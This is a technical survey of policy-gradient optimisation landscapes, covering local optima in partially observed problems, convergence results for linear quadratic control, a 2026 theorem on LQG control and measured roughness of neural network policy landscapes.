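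For general problems, Müller and Montúfar describe the feasible occupancy measures as the part of the polytope that satisfies certain polynomial equations and inequalities, assuming that the policy visits every state and that the observations satisfy a technical independence condition. The degree of the polynomials grows with the number of states that can produce the same observation. If each observation identifies its state, the degree is one and the constraints are linear again. This description also limits the number of stationary points. For an agent that sees nothing and has two actions, the return has in general at most as many stationary points as there are states, plus the two deterministic policies. The limit is four for the two-state agent, which has three: the two ends and the peak in cost at 0.325.

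Hidden state can also make a random policy better than any deterministic one. If the two-state problem is changed so that the agent earns 1 whenever it switches sides, an agent that sees its state switches every time and earns a discounted total of 5 with γ = 0.8. A blind agent that always goes right switches at most once and earns 0.6 on average, while one that tosses a fair coin at every step earns 2.5. The k-step guarantee of DeWeese and Qu compares the learner only with the best deterministic policy, which here earns 0.6.

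The best memoryless policy can also depend on where runs start. In the original two-state problem with a discount factor of 0.4, staying on the left forever has a lower discounted cost than crossing over. An agent that cannot see its state should always go left if more than 8/9 of its runs start on the left, and otherwise always go right, whereas an agent that sees its state should stay where it is in either case. Using an exploratory starting distribution can therefore change which memoryless policy is best, although it does not change the best policy in the full class.

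As Müller and Montúfar note, finding the best memoryless stochastic policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm, including gradient ascent, is likely to solve all such problems. Letting the agent remember its past observations enlarges the class of policies, but finding the best policy with unlimited memory is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps and undecidable over an infinite horizon.

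### Counting the local optima

Hardness results concern the worst case. To see how common multiple optima are in problems not designed to be hard, Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, ran gradient ascent on POMDPs with random transition and observation probabilities, rewards between 0 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. The problems had 8 to 24 states, two to four actions and two or three observations. For each combination of sizes, they generated 20 problems with 10 starting distributions each. For each problem and starting distribution, they trained a memoryless softmax policy from 50 random initialisations, with 3,000 steps of size 0.005 per run. They computed the return by solving the model's equations, so there was no sampling noise. They counted final returns within about 0.1 of each other as the same optimum.

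| States | Mean number of distinct optima | Share of cases with more than one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.82 | 64% |
| 12 | 2.05 | 75% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 79% |
| 20 | 2.67 | 88% |
| 24 | 2.80 | 86% |

Multiple optima are therefore the normal case in these problems. The number of states tripled while the number of observations stayed at two or three, so agents in the larger problems also had less information about their state. The increase with size could be due to either the larger number of states or this loss of information.

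Anderson and Montúfar call the counts lower bounds, since 50 starting points may miss some optima and the tolerance merges those with similar returns. The counts may also be too high, because softmax policies can linger on plateaus, and a run that has not finished after 3,000 steps can look like a separate optimum. Another experiment compared each partially observed problem with a version in which the agent sees the state, where every run should approach the same return. With four actions, the best and worst runs in the fully observed version still differed by 0.15 to 0.30 on average, more than the tolerance of 0.1. Some of the counted optima may therefore be unfinished runs, especially in the problems with four actions. With two actions the difference was at most about 0.05, so those counts are more reliable.

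With full observation, at most 5% of runs ended materially below the best one in any of the 18 combinations of sizes, compared with 10% to 37% with partial observation. It is less certain how much return the bad runs lose. For problems with 8 states, the best and worst runs in the comparison differed by about 21 on average. But in the counting experiment, the value functions of the best and worst optima were only about 10 apart, and the difference in return cannot exceed that distance.

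Anderson and Montúfar also tested whether memory removes the extra optima. They let the policy depend on the current observation and zero, one or two earlier ones, and trained the larger policies for longer. The table shows the average difference between the best and worst runs.

| States, actions, observations | No memory | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Full observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
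| 4, 2, 2 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 1.34 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 8, 3, 2 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Remembering two observations reduced the difference in three of the four settings and nearly doubled it in the third row. In both settings with 8 states, the share of suboptimal runs rose with memory, from 21% to 31% and from 26% to 33%. The differences vary widely between problems, with standard deviations mostly larger than the averages, and the no-memory figures are many times smaller than those in the earlier comparison for the same sizes. The experiment gives little reason to expect that a short memory makes the landscape benign. A longer memory brings the policy closer to one that knows the state, but when there are two possible observations, each additional one remembered doubles the number of parameters.

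## Linear control: a landscape worked out almost completely

An agent that steers a motor or a drone has infinitely many states, so its policy class is always restricted, and restricted classes usually bring local optima. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is an exception. Its state x and control u are vectors that evolve by

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ,

where A and B are fixed matrices, and the agent pays a cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu at every step, with Q and R positive definite. The first term penalises being away from zero and the second penalises effort. The objective is the expected total cost over a random starting state x₀. A classical result of control theory is that the best control is a linear function of the state, u = −K·x, so one can search over the *gain matrix* K alone. Control theorists minimise cost instead of maximising return, so a local minimum of the cost is a local maximum of the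 return.

### The scalar case

Let the state and the control be single numbers, let A, B, Q and R all equal 1, and let the starting state have mean square 1. Under the gain k the state shrinks by the factor 1−k at every step, and the cost is a geometric series:

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1−k)²) = (1 + k²) / (2k − k²), for 0 < k < 2.

Outside the range 0 < k < 2, the state never decays to zero and the cost is infinite. At k = 0 the agent does nothing, and at k = 2 each step reverses the state's sign without shrinking it. Inside the range, the derivative of the cost is 2(k² + k − 1)/(2k − k²)², which is zero only at k = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, where the cost is about 1.618. Gradient descent with small enough steps converges to this point from any start in the range.

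The cost also equals −1 + 1/(2k) + 5/(2(2−k)), a constant plus two convex functions, so it is convex in this case.

### Why convexity fails for matrices

With two states, take A and B to be identity matrices, so that one step multiplies the state by I − K. Consider two gains for which this product is

M₁ = [0, 10; 0, 0] and M₂ = [0, 0; 10, 0],

with a semicolon between the rows. M₁ moves ten times the second coordinate into the first and erases everything else, and M₂ does the reverse. Under either gain the state is exactly zero after two steps. The gain halfway between them gives [0, 5; 5, 0], which passes each coordinate to the other, five times larger, forever. Its cost is infinite, although both ends have finite cost. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give a similar example with three states.

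A bent path avoids the explosion. Along it, the 10 in M₁ first shrinks to 0, which gives the gain K = I, and then the entry that equals 10 in M₂ grows from 0 to 10. If the starting coordinates are uncorrelated with mean square 1, the cost along the path is 4 + 3m², where m is the current value of the changing entry, so the cost falls from 304 to 4 and then rises back to 304.

Such a path through stabilising gains always exists. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Tang and Li, 2021) gives the argument for continuous time, where the state follows a differential equation. K is stabilising if and only if some positive definite matrix P makes (A−BK)P + P(A−BK)ᵀ negative definite. The product of K and P makes this condition non-convex, so one substitutes L = KP. The condition is then linear in P and L, the pairs that satisfy it form a convex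 set, and K = LP⁻¹ recovers the gain. P plays the same role as the share of time d(s) in finite problems, where one also mixes products and then divides.

### Gradient domination

Fazel and colleagues compute the gradient as

∇C(K) = 2·E·Σ, with E = (R + BᵀPB)K − BᵀPA.

In this formula, xᵀPx is the cost of starting from x under K, and Σ is the expected sum of x·xᵀ over all states along a run. As in the policy gradient theorem, one factor describes how much better the agent could act and the other, Σ, describes which states it visits.

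The proof of gradient domination begins with the performance difference lemma, which holds here with costs in place of rewards. Suppose the agent uses another gain K′ for one step at state x and then returns to K. The change in cost is quadratic in K′ − K, and completing the square shows that it is never below

−xᵀ·Eᵀ(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹E·x.

The gain that attains this minimum, K − (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹E, is the same for every x. The best one-step response to a linear policy is therefore linear, so the class is closed under policy improvement, the condition that Fazel and colleagues use implicitly and that Bhandari and Russo later made general. Adding up the bound over the states the optimal controller visits, and then expressing E through the gradient, gives

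C(K) − C(K*) ≤ ‖Σ*‖ / (μ² · σ(R)) · ‖∇C(K)‖².

Σ* is the matrix Σ of the optimal gain K*, σ(R) is the smallest eigenvalue of R, and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x₀·x₀ᵀ. The ratio ‖Σ*‖/μ² corresponds to the distribution mismatch coefficient. If the starting states cover every direction of the state space, the ratio is finite and every stationary point is optimal. If all runs started from one fixed vector, Σ could be singular, and the gradient could then vanish at a gain that is not optimal.

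This is the squared form of gradient domination, whereas finite problems under the direct parameterisation satisfy only the first-power form. The difference arises because the control cost uᵀRu makes the one-step problem strongly convex in u in every state.

The scalar case shows where the bound is loose. At k = 1 the cost is 2 and the gap is 0.382. The sum of the one-step bounds gives 0.390, which is nearly exact. The final inequality gives 4.68 because it replaces R + BᵀPB by R and drops a factor of 4 from the denominator.

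### Step sizes near the edge of stability

Gradient domination gives fast convergence only if the cost is also smooth, and the LQR cost is not smooth over its whole domain. In the scalar case, the gradient at k = 0.01 is about −5,000, so a gradient step with step size 0.001 would move k to about 5, where the cost is infinite.

The cost only has to be smooth on the set of gains that cost no more than the initial one, as Cen and Chi explain in their survey. From k = 0.1, where the cost is 5.32, this set runs from 0.1 to 1.58, and the second derivative on it is at most L, about 1,001. Suppose a step of size at most 1/L left the set. The bound L holds up to the point of leaving, so the cost there would be lower than at the start of the step, and hence lower than the initial cost. But the cost at the point of leaving equals the initial cost, so no step can leave the set. The same L therefore applies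 throughout, and each step closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap to the minimum cost.

The guaranteed convergence rate is again pessimistic. With a step size of 0.001, starting from k = 0.1, gradient descent reaches a gap of 0.01 in roughly 230 steps, while the rate in Cen and Chi's statement of the theorem guarantees this only after about 6,900. Policy iteration reaches a gap of 0.001 in two rounds, moving k from 0.1 to 0.842 and then to 0.637.

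Fazel and colleagues extend the guarantee to the case where A, B, Q and R are unknown. The learner adds random perturbations to K, runs each perturbed controller for a while, and estimates the gradient from how the cost varies with the perturbation. The data and computation required grow polynomially with the size and difficulty of the problem. The learner must start with a stabilising gain, because every other gain has infinite cost and no gradient to follow.

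### Two changes that create traps

In *static output feedback*, the controller sees only a measurement y = C·x, which has fewer components than the state x, and reacts to it directly through u = −K·y. This is the linear counterpart of a memoryless policy in a problem with hidden state. The set of stabilising gains K can be disconnected.

A continuous-time system with three states, one control and one measurement is enough. Such a system is stable if all roots of its characteristic polynomial have negative real parts. Choose the system so that under u = −k·y the polynomial is

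s³ + (1+k)·s² + (1+k)·s + 4.5k.

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a cubic of this form is stable if its coefficients are positive and the product of the middle two exceeds the last. Here that means k > 0 and (1+k)² > 4.5k, or (k − ½)(k − 2) > 0, so the stabilising gains are those between 0 and ½ and those above 2. For gains between ½ and 2, the system oscillates with growing amplitude. If these oscillations affect the cost, each stabilising interval has a minimum, and unless the two are equal, the higher one is a suboptimal local minimum. Descent with small steps from k = 0.3 can't reach k = 3. With more inputs and outputs, the number of separate stabilising regions can grow exponentially, as Zheng and colleagues report from earlier work.

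The other change leaves the state visible and enlarges the policy class. Take the stable scalar system xₜ₊₁ = 0.9·xₜ + uₜ with Q = R = 1, and let runs start at 1 or −1 with equal probability. The best linear policy has k ≈ 0.538 and costs 1.48. Now allow piecewise linear policies of the form

u = −α₁·max(w₁x, 0) − α₂·max(w₂x, 0),

with four adjustable parameters. This class contains every linear policy, since one term can handle positive states and the other negative states. But suppose that w₁ and w₂ are both positive. Then both terms vanish for negative x, and the agent does nothing there. If α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ = 0.538, the agent acts optimally at positive states, and no small change of the parameters affects its behaviour at negative ones. The point is therefore a local minimum. Runs from −1 cost 5.26, and the average is 3.37, more than twice the optimum.

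This trap comes from how the policy is parameterised. If the parameters were one gain for positive states and one for negative states, the derivative with respect to the second gain would be nonzero and descent would continue. A larger policy class can thus have a worse landscape than a smaller one that already contains the best policy.

### Controllers with memory

Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, mentioned earlier, hides the state behind noise. In continuous time,

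dx/dt = A·x + B·u + w, y = C·x + v,

where w and v are random disturbances, and the objective is the long-run average cost. A good controller has to remember past measurements. It has an internal state ξ of its own:

dξ/dt = A_K·ξ + B_K·y, u = C_K·ξ.

B_K determines how measurements enter the memory, A_K how the memory evolves, and C_K how it drives the control. A *full-order* controller has as many internal states as the system. The best full-order controller is also the best of any order, and control theory has long had a formula for it, which combines the LQR gain with the Kalman filter, an estimator of x from past measurements. A learner that adjusts A_K, B_K and C_K by gradient descent instead of using the formula faces a more complicated landscape than in LQR.

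Part of the complication is that replacing ξ by T·ξ, for any invertible matrix T, changes the three parameter matrices but not the agent's controls. This symmetry gives every controller infinitely many equivalent versions, some with arbitrarily large entries, so no optimum is isolated.

The symmetry also explains why the set of stabilising controllers can split into two disconnected pieces. Zheng and colleagues consider the scalar system with A = B = C = 1, which is unstable without control. A full-order controller stabilises it exactly when A_K < −1 and B_K·C_K < A_K. B_K and C_K must therefore have opposite signs, and no continuous path can swap the signs without leaving the set, because B_K and C_K would have to pass through zero. The two pieces are mirror images, because changing the sign of ξ turns one into the other without changing the controller's behaviour.

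Zheng and colleagues prove that there are never more than two pieces and that they mirror each other in this way, so a learner can start in either one without disadvantage. Their proof maps pairs, each made up of a point in a convex set and an invertible matrix, onto the stabilising controllers. The convex set is connected, and the invertible matrices form two connected pieces, one with positive and one with negative determinant. There is only one piece of stabilising controllers if some controller with one fewer internal state also stabilises the system, which is always the case for a system that is stable on its own.

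### Stationary points that do nothing

A controller is *controllable* if the measurements can steer every part of its internal state, and *observable* if every part of that state affects the control it outputs. If it has both properties, none of its internal state is useless. Zheng and colleagues prove that a full-order stationary point with both properties is globally optimal. For such a controller, setting the gradient to zero gives the same equations that define the Kalman filter and the LQR gain.

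Other stationary points can be suboptimal. Take the stable system with A = −1 and B = C = 1, with all noise and cost weights equal to 1, and a controller with B_K = C_K = 0 and A_K = a < 0. It never acts, and its cost is 0.5. The optimal cost is about 0.485. For small B_K and C_K the cost is approximately

0.5 + B_K·C_K / (2(1 − a)).

Changing B_K or C_K alone has no effect, because the controller must both receive observations (through B_K) and act on the system (through C_K) to influence it. The return of the two-decision chain, θ₁·θ₂, has the same shape at (0, 0). The point is a *strict saddle*, meaning that the cost curves downward in some direction, here the one in which B_K and C_K take opposite signs.

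For some systems even this curvature disappears. Zheng and colleagues describe a two-state system where the do-nothing controller whose memory decays at rate 1 in both components is a stationary point, and the second derivative of the cost there is zero in every direction. The cost still falls in some directions, but only at third order, so the standard theorems about escaping saddle points do not apply.

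### The 2026 theorem

These results left open whether a controller with useless memory could be a local minimum. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, from September 2026, settles the question by proving that every local minimum of the full-order cost is globally optimal. It also proves that, for controllers of any order, a local minimum that is not both controllable and observable attains the best cost that any controller can reach. Yang Zheng and Yujie Tang had asked the question in 2020, while preparing the 2021 analysis. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found the first proof on July 15, 2026, and Zheng and Tang then checked and rewrote it.

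The proof studies what happens when one attaches a tiny extra memory to a controller K. Let the extra component decay at rate −λ, with λ < 0, and let it start out *decoupled*, so that it neither receives measurements nor affects anything else. The cost is then the same as without it. Now connect it weakly, with incoming couplings Δ₂₁ and outgoing couplings Δ₁₂. As with the ear and the mouth, either set of couplings alone changes nothing, so the second derivative of the cost contains only products of the two. The paper computes it as

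4 · tr( Δ₂₁ · R_K(−λ)ᵀ · Δ₁₂ ).

R_K(s) is a matrix whose entries are ratios of polynomials in s, and it depends only on the system, the cost and the controller K. In the scalar example above, it is 1/(4(1+s)), which gives the same curvature for the do-nothing controller as before.

The function R_K also gives a test for global optimality. A classical change of variables, the *Youla parameterisation*, describes stabilising controllers of all orders at once and makes the cost convex. In these variables, a controller is optimal if and only if the first derivative of the cost vanishes, which is equivalent to R_K(s) = 0 for all s. Earlier work gave a version of this criterion for sufficiently large controllers, and the 2026 paper removes the restriction on size.

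The theorem then follows in a few steps.

1. Let K be a local minimum with some useless memory. Slightly changing how the useless part evolves does not change the cost, so the neighbouring controllers obtained in this way are local minima too.
2. Rescaling the memory weakens the links between the useless part and the rest. In the limit the useless part is fully decoupled, and the cost still has no negative curvature there.
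3. Reversing the sign of the outgoing couplings reverses the sign of the second derivative. Since it is never negative, it must be zero for all couplings.
4. So far this holds for a small range of ways in which the useless part can evolve. The second derivative is an analytic function, and an analytic function that vanishes on an open region vanishes everywhere on a connected domain. It is therefore zero for every λ < 0.
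5. Hence R_K(−λ) = 0 for every λ < 0. A ratio of polynomials with infinitely many zeros is identically zero, so K is globally optimal.

By the same formula, the escape described earlier works for almost every choice of the decoupled states that replace a stationary controller's useless memory. If K is suboptimal, R_K is not identically zero, so it vanishes for at most finitely many values of λ, and a randomly drawn λ gives a strict saddle with probability 1. In the system with vanishing curvature, R_K is 5(s−1)/(36(s+1)(s+2)). Its only zero, s = 1, corresponds to λ = −1, the decay rate that made the second derivative disappear, and any other rate gives a direction of descent.

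### Too little memory

The theorem needs a full-order controller. The paper shows this with a two-state oscillator,

A = [0, 1; −1, 0], B = [1; 0], C = [1, 0],

with all noise and cost weights equal to 1. A controller with a single internal state, dξ/dt = a·ξ + b·y and u = c·ξ, stabilises the oscillator when a < 0 and bc < 0. Its cost is

(4a² + 4 + 5b²c² − b³c³) / (2abc).

The minimum over all such controllers is 4√2 ≈ 5.66, at a = −2√2 and bc = −2. Controllers with two internal states reach 10(√2−1)·√(2√2−1) ≈ 5.60. The best one-state controller uses all its memory, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it is a local minimum that costs more than the overall optimum. Adding a second, decoupled internal state with λ = −1 turns it into a saddle. The cost then falls if the new state's incoming and outgoing couplings grow equally with the same sign, and rises if they grow equally with opposite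 signs.

That example is not a trap among one-state controllers, because none of them does better. Changing B to [1; 1] creates a suboptimal local minimum. The stabilising one-state controllers then form two separate regions in terms of a and the product bc, and each contains a strict local minimum, one with a cost of about 7.44 and the other about 17.97. A learner in the region with the worse minimum can't leave it with small steps, but adding one decoupled internal state turns that minimum into a saddle here as well.

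### Reaching the optimum

The absence of bad local minima does not guarantee that gradient descent converges to the optimum. In LQR the cost grows without limit as the gain approaches the edge of stability, which keeps the iterates within the stabilising set. In LQG the cost can stay finite near that edge. For the stable scalar system above, the controllers with A_K = 0, B_K = −ε and C_K = ε are stabilising for every nonzero ε, and their cost is (1 + 3ε² + ε⁴)/2. As ε shrinks to zero, the cost tends to 0.5, but the limiting controller is not stabilising. Each controller also has equivalent versions with the same cost and arbitrarily large parameters. Gradient descent could therefore in principle drift towards the edge of stability or towards infinity, and it can also spend a long time near a saddle.

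LQG also does not satisfy gradient domination in these parameters, because the gradient is zero at suboptimal saddles. Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem*, restore it by changing the parameters. Their controller has no internal state and computes the control from the last p controls and measurements. The Kalman filter's estimate of the state is a fixed matrix S times this history, plus an error that shrinks geometrically as p grows. If the controller's gain on the history has the form K·S, choosing K is an LQR problem in the estimated state, and gradient domination and smoothness hold when the history is unlimited. A finite history adds an error that also shrinks geometrically with p.

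The result of Fallah and colleagues depends heavily on restricting gains to the form K·S, because S contains the system's matrices and the optimal filter. They contrast it with the result of Sadamoto and Tanaka, who let gradient descent adjust the whole gain on the history and prove convergence only to approximately stationary points.

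## Neural network policies: what is proved and what has been measured

For most problems outside linear control, engineers use a neural network as the policy. The network processes the state in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a *bias*, and applies a fixed *activation function*. The weights and biases are the parameters. Zeng and colleagues prove that the superlevel sets of the return are connected for very wide networks. Researchers have measured far narrower networks, whose landscapes are much rougher in places.

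### The connectedness theorem for wide networks

As in the tabular case, the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a process that is ergodic under every policy. The last layer applies a softmax to produce the action probabilities. There are three further conditions:

- No two states have the same features, which are the numbers the network receives as input.
- The activation function f is strictly monotonic and takes every real value. It must also not equal any finite sum of rescaled and shifted copies of itself, p₁·f(x−q₁) + p₂·f(x−q₂) + …, with distinct nonzero shifts.
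- The first layer has at least twice as many units as there are states, and every later layer has fewer units than the one before it, down to one unit per action in the last.

The set of all weights and biases with return at least λ is then connected for every λ. The same path again works for every reward function, so the minimax theorem for poisoned rewards extends to these networks.

Leaky ReLU, which returns x for positive x and a small multiple such as 0.01x for negative x, satisfies the condition on f. Ordinary ReLU does not, because it returns 0 for every negative input. Tanh is strictly increasing but also fails, because it stays between −1 and 1. The requirement about shifted copies excludes f(x) = x, since x = 2(x−1) − (x−2). With f(x) = x, all the layers before the softmax would reduce to a single linear map.

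The features have to differ between states because a network gives the same output for states with identical features. In the two-state problem of Bhandari and Russo, identical features would produce the same disconnected superlevel sets as the one-parameter class, however large the network.

### Why width gives connectedness

The proof connects two networks by a path along which the weights change a lot but the policy changes only in the last step. It adapts an argument that Quynh Nguyen published in 2019 for supervised learning with neural networks.

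1. Write the first layer's outputs as a table with one row per state. By adjusting the first two layers together, one can make the rows linearly independent without changing the policy.
2. A suitable set of |S| units now carries everything the second layer needs. The outgoing weights of the other units can shrink to zero, after which their incoming weights can change freely. Using these spare units, one rebuilds the first layer of one network into a copy of the other's. This is why the width has to be twice the number of states.
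3. Since the later layers get narrower, one can run them backwards. From a table of action probabilities, take logarithms, solve for the outputs of the layer below, apply the inverse of f, and continue down to the second layer. This gives second-layer weights that produce exactly the desired policy and vary continuously with it.
4. Change the remaining weights of one network into those of the other, recomputing the second-layer weights on the way so that the policy stays the same.
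5. The two networks now differ only in the second layer. Move the policy along the occupancy path from the tabular proof and compute the matching weights at each point.

The return is constant during steps 1 to 4 and changes linearly in step 5. Step 4 requires each layer to be strictly narrower than the one before it, because the invertible square matrices form two separate pieces, as in LQG control, while the non-square matrices of full rank form a single connected piece.

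### A problem with a million states

With a million states, the first layer needs two million units. If the input has 20 features and there are four actions, the smallest such network has 42 million parameters in its first layer and 8 million in its output layer. A table of action probabilities for the same problem has 4 million entries. A second hidden layer of 1,000 units would add about two billion weights.

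That network is small compared with language models, but a problem with a million states is also small. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has a state of 11 numbers. Rounding each to ten possible values gives 100 billion states, so the theorem would require 200 billion units in the first layer. Without rounding, the number of states is infinite and the theorem does not apply. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) uses a hopper policy with 64 hidden units in its experiments.

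Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are impractical when there are many states, and they are trying to relax the condition. The difficulty seems to me more than technical, because step 3 relies on the network being able to give every state its own action probabilities. A practical network is useful because it cannot do this and has to treat similar states alike.

The theorem thus mainly extends the tabular result to another parameterisation, and it does little to explain why training succeeds with networks of ordinary size.

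Even a network that meets every condition can have suboptimal stationary points. One example is a network with four leaky ReLU units in the first layer and two outputs, applied to the two-state problem with distinct features. If all its weights are zero and its first-layer biases are 1, its policy is the same in both states, and the output biases alone determine the probability θ of going right. Among policies that are the same in both states, the cost peaks at about 6.67 when θ = 0.325, so changing the output biases at that point has no first-order effect. Changing an output weight has the same effect as changing a bias, because every first-layer unit outputs 1 in both states. Changing the first layer has no effect, because the output weights are zero. The whole gradient is therefore zero, although the best policy has a cost of 1.2.

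Connected superlevel sets also rule out less for neural network policies than for tabular ones. Doubling the incoming weights and bias of a leaky ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged, so such a network has no strict local maxima, and connectedness does not rule out flat ones.

### Probing a landscape in random directions

For practical networks, researchers measure the landscape instead. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, start at a parameter vector θ, draw a random direction d of length 1, and evaluate the return a small distance α away on either side. If Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the two changes in return, then approximately

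Δ₊ − Δ₋ = 2α · ∇J(θ)·d and Δ₊ + Δ₋ = α² · dᵀHd,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The difference measures the slope along d and the sum measures the curvature. At the point (0, 0) of the two-decision chain, the two changes are always equal. They are positive for half of all directions and negative for the other half, which identifies a saddle.

Their first experiment used a 5×5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. The policy had a separate softmax score for each cell and action, and the gradient was exact. About a quarter of the random initialisations still ended at a suboptimal policy. At one of these policies, the gradient was negligible and the objective curved slightly downwards in every sampled direction. With an entropy bonus that faded out during training, no run ended at a suboptimal policy.

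Every cell is reachable, so by the earlier theory there are no suboptimal stationary points at finite scores. The failed runs must therefore have been on a plateau or drifting towards a bad deterministic policy. Ahmed and colleagues found a sharp valley on the straight line between a suboptimal solution and an optimal one. The occupancy path avoids that valley because this is a full policy class.

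They then trained simulated robots with policies whose mean action is a linear function of the state, plus Gaussian noise of fixed size σ. On Hopper and Walker, a two-legged robot, the best learning rate for σ = 1 was ten times that for σ = 0.1, and the noisier policies reached final rewards two to eight times as high. Around one poor Hopper solution, the return without noise curved downwards in 84% of the sampled directions. With σ = 1, nearly all the curvature was too small to distinguish from measurement error, and the return rose steadily along a straight line in parameter space from this solution to a better one. There was no such path between other pairs of solutions. On HalfCheetah, noise made hardly any difference to the landscape or the final reward.

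These policies have only hundreds of parameters, and the method becomes less sensitive as that number grows. In n dimensions, the squared component of a random unit vector along any fixed direction averages 1/n. If a policy has a million parameters and the return curves upwards in just one direction, a typical probe picks up about a millionth of that curvature.

### One update, many returns

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied the landscape in the directions that training takes. They saved 600 neural network policies from runs of three common algorithms, TD3, SAC and PPO. From each policy they made 1,000 single updates, each with a different batch of data, and measured the return of every updated policy. The simulator and the evaluated policies were deterministic and every evaluation started from the same state, so any variation in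 return came from the parameters.

Policies with the same average return differed widely in how much their returns varied after an update. For some, up to about 10% of single updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. In the TD3 policies examined, these drops came from a misstep. Until then, the failing robot collected rewards at almost the same rate as a successful one. After the misstep, the walker fell, which ended the episode, while HalfCheetah got stuck in a position where it earned little and only sometimes recovered.

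Some policies are therefore one small update from failure even though their return is high. Rahn and colleagues reduced this risk by rejecting any update that worsened the average of the worst returns after further updates, which takes many extra evaluations per step. The 2026 paper *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* adds a theoretical reason to prefer flat regions. It proves that, for Gaussian policies with fixed noise, a maximum that is robust to small changes in the parameters is also robust to small changes in the actions.

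Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, repeated the measurement with PPO on four tasks, with ten runs each. They suspected that the spread is large where the *critic*, the network that estimates values during training, tracks the actual returns poorly. To reduce the spread, they used a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns and added a penalty for distributions with extreme tails. The table shows the standard deviation of the return after one update and the correlation between the variation in the critic's estimates and the variation in the returns.

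| Task | Correlation | PPO | PPO with Rahn's rejection rule | PPO with tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The spread occurs in all four tasks, and the penalty cuts it by about three quarters in two of them. The explanation is less certain, because Ant and Hopper have nearly the same correlation yet the penalty reduces the spread by 27% in one and 75% in the other. On HalfCheetah, both remedies make things worse.

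Older plots look much smoother. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots the return around policies that PPO and SAC found for Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and a simulated humanoid, and finds almost spherical peaks. Optimising a fixed sequence of motor commands instead of a policy gave landscapes with many more separate peaks. The older and newer plots may differ only in scale, since a landscape that looks smooth over large distances can still have many small drops in return.

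### Chaos and the limits of differentiability

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for rough landscapes. Slightly changing a parameter of a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces a run that differs a little from the original. If the distance between the two runs grows by a factor g per step in the long run, the logarithm of g is the *Lyapunov exponent*. A system with bounded states and a positive exponent is typically chaotic.

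After t steps the rewards differ by about δ·gᵗ, with weight γᵗ. If g·γ is below 1, these differences add up to a multiple of δ, and the return changes in proportion to the parameter. If g·γ is above 1, the terms grow until the runs are as far apart as the state space allows, which takes about T = log(1/δ)/log g steps. From then on the rewards differ by at most a constant, and discounting limits the rest to about

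γ^T/(1−γ) = δ^α/(1−γ), with α = log(1/γ)/log g.

Since α is below 1, the return can change far more than in proportion to δ. For γ = 0.99, the threshold is growth of just over 1% per step.

A variant of one of their examples shows how severe this can be. The state starts at 0 and lies between −1 and 1, the policy moves it to 2s + b, clipped to that range, and each step costs |s|. With b = 0, the state never moves and the total cost is 0. With γ = 0.9, setting b to one millionth raises the total cost to 1.38, and making b a million times smaller lowers it only to 0.17. Here α is 0.15, and the cost becomes infinitely steep as b approaches 0 from either side.

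The theorem guarantees only that the return is at least as smooth as δ^α. A chaotic system can still have a smooth return, for example when the reward is constant. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which estimates Lyapunov exponents for trained policies, wrongly summarises the result as a condition the return must meet to be smooth. Wang and colleagues note that the return is always smooth when the horizon is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. But if g = 1.1, the separation can in principle grow by a factor of 10⁴¹ over 1,000 steps, so the slope may be too steep for any practical step size.

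Randomness in the policy also restores differentiability. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed size σ to its actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope with respect to the mean action is at most of order 1/(σ·(1−γ)²), however chaotic the dynamics are. This bound becomes useless only as σ tends to zero. Wang and colleagues consider that limit because robots usually run deterministic policies. The bound is consistent with the smoothing that Ahmed and colleagues measured.

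Wang and colleagues tested for roughness by adding random noise to the parameters and recording how the variance of the return shrank with the size of the noise. On a log-log plot, the slope is about 2 if the return changes in proportion to the change in the parameters, and a lower slope indicates roughness. An inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, gave 1.98. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaos, they estimated α, which is half the slope, at 0.43 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so the perturbation has to shrink fivefold to halve the change in return. The hopper's return was almost a straight line along the gradient for γ = 0.8 but looked irregular for γ = 0.99. They measured at randomly drawn parameters and evaluated the policies without noise, so the results do not show how rough the landscape is along a training run.

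*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) concludes from the same exponent that if a small update can change the return this much, the value network needs more training steps between policy updates to keep up.

### Valleys on straight lines

Rahn and colleagues came closest to testing connectedness in practical policy networks. In each environment they took 500 pairs of policies from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs. They evaluated 100 intermediate policies on the straight line between each pair and counted how often the return fell below a tenth of that of the worse policy in the pair. This almost never happened between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them, but the lines between policies from different runs often crossed wide regions of low return.

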